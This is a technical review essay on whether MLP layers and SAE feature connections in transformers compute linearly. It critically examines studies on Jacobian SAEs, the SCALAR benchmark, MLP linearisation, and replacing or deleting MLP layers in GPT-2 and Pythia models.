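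Models can work without massive activations, though. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while attention sinks remained about as common. Adding attention gates that depended on the current token removed most of the massive activations and most of the sinks. Neither change noticeably worsened the models' predictions. The outlier features in Pythia-70M may therefore reflect how standard transformers control attention and have little to do with the meaning of the text.

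### Can outlier features steer a model?

Riggs and colleagues remark that the nonlinear features help the model to predict text but are not useful for steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations). They add in a footnote that the causal role of these features would be worth investigating. If they are right about steering, a researcher who wants to control a model could ignore most of the features that the linear connector fits badly.

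Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, report results that seem to contradict this. They subtracted a model's average activations on one set of texts from those on another, and added the difference to the residual stream. In one version they changed only the entries with the largest average magnitudes. This gave higher accuracy than changing all entries in 34 of the 57 subjects covered by MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The advantage is modest. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five, treating the subjects as independent and ignoring ties.

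For each subject, Roh and colleagues also found the single entry whose removal hurt accuracy most. Setting that entry to zero at every layer lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%, about the level of random guessing.

But an entry of the stream is not an SAE feature. In Gemma 2 2B, entry 334 averaged 2,048 on the start-of-text marker, 147 on "biology" and 138 on "Krebs" in a question about cellular respiration. It combines an extreme value at the start with a much weaker response to the topic. An SAE could assign these to separate features, and steering might work through the topic feature alone. So the experiment doesn't show that changing an outlier feature would steer the model.

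Interventions on the first token itself come closer to a test. Normally this token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector contains no information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets it attend to the whole prompt at one layer. Across four models that process images and text, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

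*ZeroTuning* (2025) instead adjusts how much attention the first token receives. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by 2.4.

So editing what happens at the first token can change how well a model performs, but these experiments did not use such edits to choose a topic, opinion or tone. They also used much larger models than Pythia-70M, and none edited an SAE's outlier features. The remark remains plausible for outlier features if steering means controlling content, but it is much less plausible for nonlinear features in general, because half of the worst features in layers 1 to 4 were not outlier features.

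### A computation that needs a conjunction

Some of those other features may be conjunctions, which are active only when two inputs are both present. The "not-good" feature that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear language model resembles one. In a standard MLP layer, a single ReLU neuron with a negative bias can compute a conjunction. With one neuron per pair, a layer would need 499,500 neurons to compute the conjunction of every pair of 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that far fewer are enough if only a few features are active at a time and small errors are acceptable. For a maximum error of ε, the required number is proportional to 1/ε², apart from factors that grow slowly with the number of features.

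In this construction, each neuron takes a small random group of features as input, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its group are active. A later layer computes whether features A and B are both active by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose groups contain both.

Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and five of them also read a third feature, D. If only A and B are active, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only A and D are active, the five neurons that read D output 1 and the rest output 0, so the average is 0.05. Each neuron responds to many pairs, but the average over many neurons identifies one pair quite reliably.

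The proof shows that an MLP layer could work this way, but not that any trained language model does. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) provides some support from small trained networks, which it analyses as circuits of two-input ANDs.

A linear connector can barely detect a rare conjunction. Suppose a and b each occur alone on 5% of tokens and together on 0.1%, and the output feature is a AND b. Large weights would cause false positives on the 10% of tokens with only one input, so the best weights are only about 0.02 each, and the connector predicts 0.04 when the true value is 1. Its mean squared error is 0.00096, only 4% lower than if it always predicted zero. For XOR with the same frequencies, a + b removed 96% of the error relative to that baseline.

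The MLP connector could compute this feature exactly, even without constants, because a − ReLU(a − b) is the smaller of a and b. If the activations are already normalised, the loss difference is 0.00096, just below the threshold of 0.001, so this conjunction would count as linear even though the linear connector misses it on almost every token where it matters.

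## Does changing an input feature have the effect a linear model predicts?

Each weight in a linear connector predicts how changing an input feature affects an output feature. If the weight is 0.5, lowering the input's activation by 1 should lower the output's by 0.5 on every token. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman derived their weights from correlations in ordinary text and did not test such predictions.

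Farnik and colleagues came closer to testing this when they varied single input features in three Pythia models and used each model's own MLP layer to calculate the effect on the output features.

### SAEs trained to have few connections

Farnik and colleagues designed their method mainly to make the connections between features sparse. Standard SAEs describe each vector with a few features, but an output feature may still depend on thousands of input features. They compare this to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which nobody could reason about. Their method, Jacobian SAEs, trains two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, and penalizes connections between the two sets of features.

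Both SAEs use TopK, an activation function that keeps the k largest activations at each token (usually 32) and sets the rest to zero. The output features are then the following function of the input features:

g = TopK(B·GELU(A·f + a) + c)

As before, A maps the input features to the MLP's hidden neurons, B maps those neurons to the output features, and a and c are constants. The formula has no layer normalisation because the first SAE's input is the vector that enters the MLP after normalisation. Because A and B contain the MLP's real weights, this calculation avoids a weakness of the Pythia-70M experiment, which replaced the MLP with a second trained network.

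The Jacobian is the table of slopes at one token. It gives the change in each output feature for a small change in each input feature. For an active input feature j and an active output feature i, the slope is

J_ij = sum over hidden neurons h of B_ih·GELU′(z_h)·A_hj

where z_h is the input to neuron h and GELU′ is the slope of GELU at that point. A and B never change, so a slope can differ between tokens only because the neurons' inputs differ. Suppose that two neurons connect a pair of features, and that the products of their weights in A and B are 0.4 and 0.3. On a token where the neurons' inputs are 1 and −2, GELU has slopes of 1.083 and −0.085, which makes J_ij equal to 0.41. If the inputs are −2 and 1 instead, J_ij is 0.29.

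The loss function for the two SAEs has three terms:

loss = error in reconstructing x + error in reconstructing y + λ·(average absolute slope over the k × k active pairs)

Here x is the MLP's input, y is its output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training leaves the MLP fixed but can change the features to make their connections simpler. Suppose an output feature is x1 + x2, the sum of two entries of the MLP's input. Its slopes are both 1 if the input features point along the two axes, but 1.41 and 0 if they point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The second choice of features reduces the sum of the slopes from 2 to 1.41 and removes one connection.

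For Pythia-410M, each SAE has 65,536 features, so a complete Jacobian would contain about 4.3 billion slopes for every token. TopK makes almost all of them zero. A small change to an inactive input feature has no effect because the feature stays outside the top 32, and an inactive output feature stays at zero. Only 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes remain, and calculating them takes just three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE.

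A strong penalty makes the reconstructions worse, mostly in the SAE on the MLP's output. For Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues found a good compromise at λ = 0.5. The Jacobian was far sparser than with standard SAEs, while the language model's predictions from the reconstructed vectors were only slightly worse. The features' automated interpretability scores were about the same.

### One input feature at a time

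In the linearity test, Farnik and colleagues varied one active input feature from 0 to at least 5 and looked at the shape of the graph of one active output feature against it. Since the median input activation is 2.5, this range covers most of the values that occur in practice.

In a sample of 10,000 graphs, 88% were straight lines, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, and 2% had neither shape. Most of that 2% curved only slightly, so their slope at one point still predicted the rest of the graph reasonably well. The paper does not name the model used for this sample.

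A second check used 10 million pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. In 97.7% of them, lowering the input activation by 1 changed the output by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the share was 97.5% of 10,000 pairs.

Most of the exceptions had a slope near zero but a large change in the output. In the Pythia-70M sample, 2.1% of pairs were of this kind, and another 0.4% were scattered outliers. Farnik and colleagues attribute the larger group to JumpReLU-like graphs in which the input starts just above the jump, so lowering it by 1 sets the output to zero.

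The second SAE's TopK can cause such a jump by itself. Suppose an output feature ranks 32nd with an activation of 0.90, and the 33rd would have 0.88 if TopK didn't set it to zero. If lowering an input raises the 33rd feature to 0.93, the first feature drops out of the top 32 and its activation falls from 0.90 to zero. Its slope before the drop was zero because the input had no direct effect on it. Some of the JumpReLU shapes may therefore reflect the choice of SAE rather than how the language model computes.

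Both checks weight every active pair equally, including the many pairs with almost no connection. For half the pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the average absolute slope was below 0.0007. Lowering such an input from 2.5 to zero changes the output by less than 0.002. These pairs count as linear because their graphs are practically flat.

A high share of passing pairs could therefore hide failures among the strong connections. If 95% of pairs were flat and half of the rest were strongly curved, 97.5% of all pairs would still pass. This extreme case is unlikely, because the exceptions that Farnik and colleagues describe mostly have slopes near zero and sudden jumps. But if only one pair in 20 were strong, the 0.4% of outliers in Pythia-70M could still make up 8% of the strong connections. Weighting each pair by the size of its slope would show how common failures are among the strong connections.

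### The same pair on different tokens

These results support linearity in each input separately. A fixed weighted sum also requires each slope to be the same on all tokens. An output such as the product of two features would pass both checks, even though its slope in each feature depends on the value of the other.

Farnik and colleagues did not test this directly, but they published statistics on the slopes in 10,000 web texts. For each pair of features, they calculated the average absolute slope and the standard deviation of the slope across tokens. The table gives the averages over all pairs, with their ratio in the last column:

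| Model and layer | Absolute slope | Standard deviation across tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0041 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0072 | 0.0021 | 29% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 | 46% |

In a fixed weighted sum, the standard deviations would be zero. Here they are between about a third and a half of the typical slope. If most of the graphs are straight lines, an input feature's own activation can't cause much of this variation, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. Most of the variation must come from whatever else is present at the token, usually the other input features.

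The ratios are rough because the median pair was active together on only two to six tokens, too few for a reliable standard deviation. A weak connection can also vary a lot relative to its size with little effect on the output. Variation in different connections may also partly cancel when their contributions are added. If 32 inputs contribute equally to an output and each contribution is independently off by 30%, the sum is off by only about 5%, though the error stays close to 30% if a single input dominates. A linear connector could therefore predict many output features well even though no individual weight is quite constant.

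A slope also doesn't show how much of an output feature's activation comes from an input feature. One pair of features in Pythia-410M fires just before the "'t" in negative contractions. On "isn" in one of the texts, the slope was 0.39 and the input's activation was 21.5. Multiplying them gives 8.5, more than the output's activation of 7.2, so something else must have lowered the output. Another pair responds to "there" in phrases such as "there was nothing else". Its slope was almost as large, at 0.33, but the input's activation was at most 0.57 in that text, so the input can account for at most about 0.19 of an output activation that reached 4.7.

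### Several input features at once

The effect of changing several features together depends on how they interact. For moderate changes Δ1 to Δ32 in the 32 active input features, the change in one output feature is approximately

(sum of J_j·Δ_j) + ½·(sum of H_jm·Δ_j·Δ_m)

as long as the same output features stay in the top 32. The first sum is what a linear model predicts. The second contains a curvature term for every combination of inputs j and m. H has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, and changing one input at a time involves only the 32 entries where j and m are the same.

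The missing 992 entries could matter even if each is small. Suppose all slopes are 1, all entries of H are 0.02, and every change is 1. When one input changes, the linear part is 1 and the curvature adds 0.01, an error of 1% that would be hard to see in a graph. When all 32 change, the linear part is 32 and the curvature adds ½ × 1,024 × 0.02 = 10.24, an error of 32%.

In a real layer, the entries have different signs and many would cancel, so the error would normally be smaller than in this example. But the entries with j = m can cancel for a particular output while those for pairs of different features don't. A researcher could test additivity directly, with little compute, by lowering a random group of two, four, eight or all 32 active features by the same fraction and comparing the result with the sum of the individual predictions. If the error stayed at a few percent for large groups,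 that would be much stronger evidence for additivity than the one-at-a-time results.

### Ordinary SAEs and random weights

The linearity results are for Jacobian SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on slopes, but the Pythia-70M experiment used ordinary SAEs. The penalty itself increases the share of straight graphs, so the 88% and 97.7% figures don't apply to ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues describe the linear share as "noticeably higher" with Jacobian SAEs, but they don't state the percentages for ordinary SAEs in the text.

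Part of this increase may come from connections that the penalty has made nearly flat. If a slightly curved connection has an average slope of 0.05 in an ordinary SAE, and the penalty reduces that slope to 0.0005, the connection then counts as linear whatever its exact shape. The penalty may also favour features whose strong connections are straight. Comparing only pairs with similar slopes in the two kinds of SAE would separate these explanations.

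Farnik and colleagues also applied their method to models with random weights, to test whether it detects something that language models learn. This check was sensible because earlier work had found that the features of standard SAEs get roughly the same interpretability scores on random models as on trained ones. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained models, for both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty increased sparsity more in trained models than in random ones.

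Farnik and colleagues used the random-weight control to test only sparsity. They do not report the shares of linear graphs for random weights, so their linearity result might not depend on training. New networks usually start with small weights, so changing a single input feature shifts each hidden neuron's input only slightly, and GELU is almost linear over such a small range. A random MLP could therefore also pass the one-at-a-time test.

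Even as a test of sparsity, the control has a weakness, because it counts the slopes above certain thresholds and this count depends on the overall size of the MLP's output. For example, slopes of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02 are all above a threshold of 0.01. If training made the MLP's output ten times smaller without changing anything else, the slopes would be 0.02, 0.005 and 0.002, and only the first would be above the threshold. The Jacobian would seem sparser even though the relative strengths of the connections had stayed the same.

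Farnik and colleagues checked for this problem when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones. They used several measures of total slope, some depending mainly on the many small values and others on the few largest. Shrinking all slopes equally would lower every measure by the same factor. In Pythia-70M, the measures that depend on small values fell much more than the others, so the penalty mostly removed weak connections. Running the same check on trained and random models would make the comparison between them more convincing.

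The experiments also cover only models with up to 410 million parameters and the older, ungated MLP design. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending the method to gated MLPs would be fairly easy, but the linearity results might not carry over.

### Cutting the connections

If a connection's graph is straight and its slope is close to zero, removing the connection should do no harm. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested how many connections between two SAEs a model can lose before its predictions change. The model was a toy transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays one character at a time.

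They first ranked the connections by importance using integrated gradients. This method multiplies an input's activation by the output's average slope along a straight path from zero to the actual activations, instead of by the slope at one point. Suppose an output is ReLU(f − 1) and f is 3, so removing f lowers the output from 2 to 0. The slope at f = 3 is 1, which predicts a drop of 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3, which predicts the correct drop of 3 × 2/3 = 2. For a fixed weighted sum, the slope is constant and the two methods agree.

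Next, Fillingham and colleagues kept the n most important connections and cut the rest. To calculate each output feature, they zeroed the input features no longer connected to it and ran the others through the MLP. They then measured how much the language model's predictions differed from the original ones. Repeating this for many values of n gives a curve, and the area under it is the SCALAR score. A low score means that a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original ones.

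Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary SAEs in total across the four layers. They were 24.5% better in layer 1 and 9.6% better in layer 2, but 14% worse in layer 3 and about 600% worse in layer 0, where the scores were too small to affect the total much. These figures use the most favourable of the 12 penalty strengths tested for each layer.

The score also includes the SAEs' reconstruction error. A variant excludes this error by comparing the predictions after each cut with those of the uncut SAEs. In layer 2, the strongest penalty lowered this variant by 91%, so far fewer connections were important. But the original score was 2.6 times as high as with no penalty, because the SAEs reconstructed the vectors less accurately.

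In layer 3, every penalty that Fillingham and colleagues tried made the variant at least 46% worse, and penalising the slopes did not reduce the number of connections that mattered. They suggest that they may have missed the right penalty strength, or that the first and last layers are harder to simplify this way. The slope at the actual activations may also poorly predict the effect of many inputs dropping to zero together.

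SCALAR doesn't settle whether features are computed linearly. Its interventions are close to what a test would need, because cutting connections changes many input features at once, which Farnik and colleagues did not do. But the benchmark never compares the resulting output activations with a linear prediction. The toy model also differs from Pythia, because Fillingham and colleagues replaced its layer normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately, to make the slopes easier to calculate. They confirmed some of their results in GPT-2 small, but only for an SAE design other than Jacobian SAEs.

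### Tracing a feature back to words

An older method, MLP linearisation, uses the MLP's slopes to turn a feature found after the activation function into a direction in the MLP's input, without a second dictionary. In January 2024, researchers applied it to GELU-1L and GELU-2L, transformers with one and two layers.

Let e be the SAE's encoder weights for one output feature. Before the SAE applies its constant and ReLU, the feature's raw score is e·MLP(x). Near a particular input, the local linear approximation of this score is n·x plus a constant, with

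n = W1ᵀ·S·W2ᵀ·e

where S is a diagonal matrix that contains GELU's slope for each hidden neuron. Multiplying n by the feature directions of an SAE on the MLP's input would give the slopes in the Jacobian. In GELU-1L, the SAE reads the hidden neurons directly, so W2 is missing from the formula.

Since x is the sum of the current word's embedding and the outputs of the attention heads, the researchers could split n·x into each part's contribution. They could also multiply n by the embeddings of all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary to predict which tokens would activate the feature.

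One feature in GELU-1L seemed to fire only on the token (' in computer code. Scores predicted from the slope at that token ranked it highest, but the Hindi character ह also ranked near the top. When the researchers put ह into a prompt, the feature did fire, though less strongly. They had not noticed this in the texts with the highest activations, where researchers usually look. Other tokens have embeddings more similar to that of (' but don't activate the feature, so similarity alone doesn't explain why the slope correctly predicted the response to ह.

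Other predictions failed. For the same feature, the method suggested that one attention head would contribute most when it read the token "Illustration", but adding this word to a few prompts had no apparent effect.

The linear approximation made a more important error on a feature for "'t", as in "doesn't". It predicted that attention hardly mattered for this feature. In one example, all earlier tokens except the start-of-text marker contributed only 0.34 to the score through attention. The researchers then used resample ablation, replacing the attention output with the output from a text on which the feature was inactive. This changed the feature's activation by 1.12.

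The researchers suggest that the MLP's nonlinearity may explain the difference, because it could respond to attention and the current word together in a way that a single slope doesn't capture. But the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The 0.34 leaves out the start-of-text marker and the attention layer's constant, while resample ablation replaces the whole attention output. The ablation also measures the difference between two texts rather than a contribution within one text. A fair comparison would multiply n by the difference between the two texts' attention outputs and check whether the result is near 1.12.

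### When the approximation holds

The researchers tested the direction n for the "'t" feature on five short prompts that differed only in their last word. They calculated n at a token where the feature was strongly active, added it to the MLP's input in each prompt, and recorded the rise in the raw score. They also calculated a new direction for each prompt and compared it with the direction for a prompt that ended in "doesn't". In the table, a cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical:

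| Last word | Raw score before | Rise in score | Cosine, normalisation frozen | Cosine, normalisation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Adding the same vector to the MLP's input raised the raw score more than twice as much for "dont" as for "testing". If the score were a fixed weighted sum of the input's entries, it would have risen by the same amount in every prompt. The effect of the direction always had the right sign, but its size depended on how active the feature already was.

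The last two columns treat layer normalisation differently. In the frozen version, the researchers held the number that normalisation divides by constant. In the other, they used the full slope, which includes the effect of changing x on that number. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised form, so the slope of normalisation along the vector itself is zero. When the current word's embedding makes up much of the stream, as it can in a small model, the full slope therefore understates that word's contribution. Freezing avoids this problem, but it isn't always better. For a feature that fires on "is" in "it is", freezing made the predicted contributions useless, while using the full slope made them agree closely with the effect of removing each component.

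A feature in the second layer of GELU-2L fires on the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': 'John'}. The researchers calculated the direction n for 48 examples that covered the full range of raw scores. The average cosine between two directions was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest scores and 0.31 among the 24 with the lowest. It was only 0.11 when the two directions came from different groups.

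Suppose that all the directions have the same length, and that each consists of a part that all the examples share and a part of its own that is unrelated to the others. The 0.70 then means that the shared part makes up 70% of the squared length. One set of weights would describe fairly well how this feature responds on strongly active tokens, but those weights would be almost unrelated to its response on inactive tokens.

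The researchers confirmed this difference by adding features from the first MLP layer to the second MLP's input, one at a time, and comparing the change in the raw score with the prediction from n. The predictions were accurate for a prompt on which the feature was strongly active and useless for one on which it was inactive. The experiment also showed that connections between ordinary SAEs can be dense, since 512 of the 16,384 features in the first layer had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean.

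Large input changes could break the linear approximation even when the feature was already active. For the apostrophe feature, the method gave the unrelated word "VERY" a high score. The researchers gradually changed the MLP's input from the apostrophe's embedding to that of "VERY" and kept the rest of the model's activity fixed. The feature's activation rose at first, as expected from the slope, then levelled off and began to fall. Farnik and colleagues saw such departures from a straight line much less often, but they changed one feature within its usual range, whereas replacing a whole embedding changes many features at once.

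The different slopes on active and inactive tokens don't rule out a weighted sum with a threshold. The sum has to match the raw score only where the feature is active, and elsewhere it just has to stay below the threshold. But weights that fit the active tokens well can still put the sum above the threshold on a token where the feature is inactive, as may have happened with "Illustration". A test of this formula should therefore include both strongly active tokens and inactive ones for which the weights predict a high score.

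## How much of an MLP layer can a linear map replace?

Researchers can also test linearity without SAEs by replacing a whole MLP layer with one linear map and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Peter Balogh did this with six models in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a preprint from March 2026. For many layers, the replacement made predictions only slightly worse, but for a few it made them far worse.

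### One layer at a time

For each layer, Balogh recorded the vectors that entered and left the MLP on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. He then used ridge regression to fit a matrix W and a constant vector b so that W·x + b approximated the MLP's output. Ridge regression is least squares with a small penalty on large weights, and it has an exact solution. The input x was the vector after layer normalisation, so the linear map did not have to approximate that nonlinear step.

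He replaced the MLP with the linear map, left the other layers unchanged and measured perplexity on different tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a 2% rise means the average loss increased by about 0.02.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Costliest layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
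| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one MLP layer with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer multiplied perplexity by six, while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raised it by less than 4%. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the increase is below 4%, but his results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this. He tested only five or six layers in those two models, so some untested layers may fall below 4%.

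He suggests that Pythia's MLPs do more nonlinear computation because they run in parallel with attention and can't use attention's output from the same block. This is plausible but untested, and the two families also differ in their training data and in how they encode word positions.

Some of the linear map's error may come from fitting it on a small sample. In Pythia-2.8B, each entry of the output has 2,561 weights to fit, about one for every four tokens. If the tokens were independent and the inputs normally distributed, least squares without a penalty would have about a third more error on new text than the best possible linear map.

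### Which tokens bear the cost?

Balogh also calculated how much replacing the original MLP with the linear map increased the loss at each token. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by 0.3%. The 95th percentile was 0.45, which lowers it by 36%.

These results suggest that the linear map lowers the loss at many tokens. Replacing layer 12 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, so the average loss rose by at most about 0.025. The 5% of tokens where the loss rose by 0.45 or more contribute at least 0.0225 to that average increase. If the two measurements used comparable text, the other 95% contribute almost nothing in total. Unless the increases jump abruptly from near zero to 0.45, the loss must fall at some of these tokens to offset the rise at others.

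A small average increase in loss doesn't mean that the model still makes the same predictions, because increases and decreases can cancel. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, would better show whether the predictions changed, because it is never negative.

Balogh then looked for words that need the nonlinear MLP. Among tokens with at least ten occurrences, he found 221 for which replacing the layer-12 MLP with a linear map raised the loss by more than 0.05 on average. He could check 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles, where the average increase stayed above 0.05 for only 47 and the loss fell on average for 40. The correlation between a token's loss increases in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and with fiction it was −0.06. In a separate test, 13 token properties, such as frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance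 in the loss increase.

He concludes that context determines where nonlinearity matters. But an average over ten noisy measurements is unreliable. If the measurements had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard error of 0.09, almost twice the cutoff. Many tokens would then get onto the list by chance and drop off it on new text, even if the linear map consistently did worse on some words than on others.

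How much the linear map worsens the model's prediction at a token also depends on how much later layers rely on the MLP's output there. The distance between the MLP's output and the linear map's would measure nonlinearity more directly.

To take advantage of the skewed distribution, Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the MLP and the linear map at each token. The classifier was only slightly better than chance at identifying the tokens where the linear map does the most harm, but in GPT-2 models it could still send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

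### The cost of deleting a layer

If a layer hardly affects the model's predictions, replacing it with anything, or even deleting it, will do little harm. Balogh doesn't report how much worse the predictions get when the layers are deleted, so his percentages need to be compared with deletion results from elsewhere.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, deleted whole blocks of GPT-2 Medium, including both attention and the MLP. Perplexity rose by 5.1% to 6.5% for each block he removed. In the same model, Balogh's linear maps cost 1.6% to 2.5% in layers 2 to 15. A simple formula combines the two kinds of result:

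share recovered = 1 − (cost of the linear map)/(cost of deletion)

Replacing the MLP with a linear map reduces performance by 2%, and deleting the whole block reduces it by 5.5%, which suggests that the linear map recovers about 64% of what the layer contributes. This estimate is rough because the two studies evaluated the model differently and deleting the MLP alone would have a different effect from deleting the block. If deleting the MLP alone reduced performance by only 3%, the linear map would have recovered a third.

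Balogh states that the linear approximation captures more than 96% of the MLP's effect in middle layers. He seems to get this figure by subtracting the increase in perplexity, which is under 4%, from 100%. This calculation would be correct only if deleting the layer doubled the perplexity.

In larger models, deleting even a whole block can have little effect. When Garcia deleted layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 2.5%, compared with 9.6% for layer 7.

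Deleting an MLP layer also harms predictions more for some tokens than for others. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) sorts tokens by the activity of seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Setting that layer's MLP output to zero raised perplexity by 10.1% in the group where all seven neurons agreed and by 43.3% where none did.

Gemma-4, a model that processes both images and text, is an extreme case. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) set the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 21 to zero. Doing this at text tokens raised the average loss on 80 answers by 0.68, which nearly doubles perplexity, while doing it at image tokens raised the loss by only 0.04. Zeroing only layer 20's MLP output at image tokens slightly lowered the loss. A linear map could therefore look like an excellent replacement for that MLP at image tokens, even though a vector of zeros would work just as well.

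A fair test would also replace the MLP with its average output. Balogh's linear map includes a constant vector, and if an MLP adds nearly the same vector at every token, the constant vector alone could recover most of the layer's effect.

### Were some MLPs harmful?

Balogh goes further, calling the nonlinear MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium "actively harmful". He replaced all four with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity first rose from 22.98 to 27.09. After 2,000 training steps it had fallen to 20.64, 10.2% below the original.

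GPT-2's original training data did not include Wikipedia, so training on Wikipedia text could explain the improvement. Balogh also ran a control, in which he gave the original model the same amount of training without replacing any layers:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original MLPs, after training | −14.8% |
| Four linear layers, after further training | −13.5% |
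| Four layers that mix the MLP with a linear map | −17.3% |

The model with four linear layers had a final perplexity about 1.5% higher than the control, so removing the nonlinearity was slightly harmful. The improvement over the original model came from the training.

Only the mixed version beat the control. It restores the nonlinear MLPs and adds trained gates that set the mix of MLP and linear-map output in each layer. On average, the linear map supplied 64% of the mixture. The improvement from restoring the nonlinear MLPs suggests they were not harmful.

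The mixed version's perplexity was 3% below the control's. This might show that mixing in a linear map is useful, but that version also has four extra paths and 262,000 gate parameters. Balogh reports one result for each version, so it is unclear how much the difference would vary between training runs. On fiction, the mixed version was 19.7% worse than the original GPT-2 Medium, presumably because it had adapted to Wikipedia.

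When Balogh replaced any one of the four layers alone, perplexity rose by at most 2.5%. If these increases compounded, replacing all four would raise perplexity by at most 10.4%, but before training it rose by 17.9%, to 27.09. The two measurements used different text, but the gap suggests that each linear map works less well when the layers before it are also approximations. Replacing 12 layers at once raised perplexity by 246%.

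A second preprint, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026), has a similar control. Whipp replaced the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 with a linear map and trained only that map on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell 6.9 points below the original model's 64. Training the original MLP in the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

### Why a good fit can still be expensive

Whipp also measured how closely a linear map reproduces an MLP's output. He fitted maps by exact least squares for all twelve layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, a small model with gated MLPs. On held-out tokens, the maps explained from 22% (layer 8) to 99.6% (layer 2) of the variance in GPT-2, and from 45% (layer 1) to 99% (the last layer) in Pythia-160M.

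These shares hardly depend on the kind of text. When Whipp repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the average change per layer was 3 to 7 percentage points. But they don't predict the cost of replacing a layer:

| Model and layer | Variance explained, whole output | Variance explained, median entry | Rise in perplexity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 79% | 63% | 2.6 |
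| GPT-2, layer 1 | 95% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 92% | 89% | 52 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 96% | 68% | 76 |

For llama-160m, a rise of 76 points nearly triples the perplexity, although the linear map explains 96% of the variance.

One reason is that the entries with the largest variance dominate the total. Suppose an output vector has one entry with a variance of 10,000 and 99 entries with a variance of 1. A linear map that predicts the first entry perfectly and the others not at all explains 99% of the variance. This happens in layer 1 of GPT-2, where the linear map fits most entries poorly, as the column for the median entry shows.

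This can't explain the result for layer 0 of Pythia-160M, where the linear map fits most entries well. Whipp attributes that result to the rest of the model being sensitive to small errors in early layers. A later layer may give a large weight to a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, so an error in that direction adds little to the unexplained variance but changes the predictions a lot.

Replacing a layer with a poorly fitting linear map can also raise perplexity relatively little. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger model with gated MLPs, a linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance. Replacing either layer raised perplexity by 15% to 26%, far less than the near tripling in llama-160m. These layers may simply matter less, but again there is no measurement of perplexity with the layer deleted for comparison.

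The two preprints disagree about layer 0 of Pythia-160M. Balogh found that replacing it raised perplexity by 16.9%, while Whipp found a rise of 52 points. For both to be right, Whipp's model would need a starting perplexity of about 308, but Balogh measured 45 for the same model. Whipp used sequences of only 128 tokens, which raises the starting perplexity but is very unlikely to raise it that much. Neither number for this layer is reliable until someone explains the difference.

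### From good features to a bad layer

The same problem arises with features. Suppose 20 output features with perpendicular directions are active at a token. Nineteen have an activation of 0.5, and a linear connector predicts each to within 0.05. The last has an activation of 10, and the connector predicts 5. The connector fits 95% of the features well, but its squared error is 24% of the output's squared length. In Pythia-70M, outlier features could have this effect.

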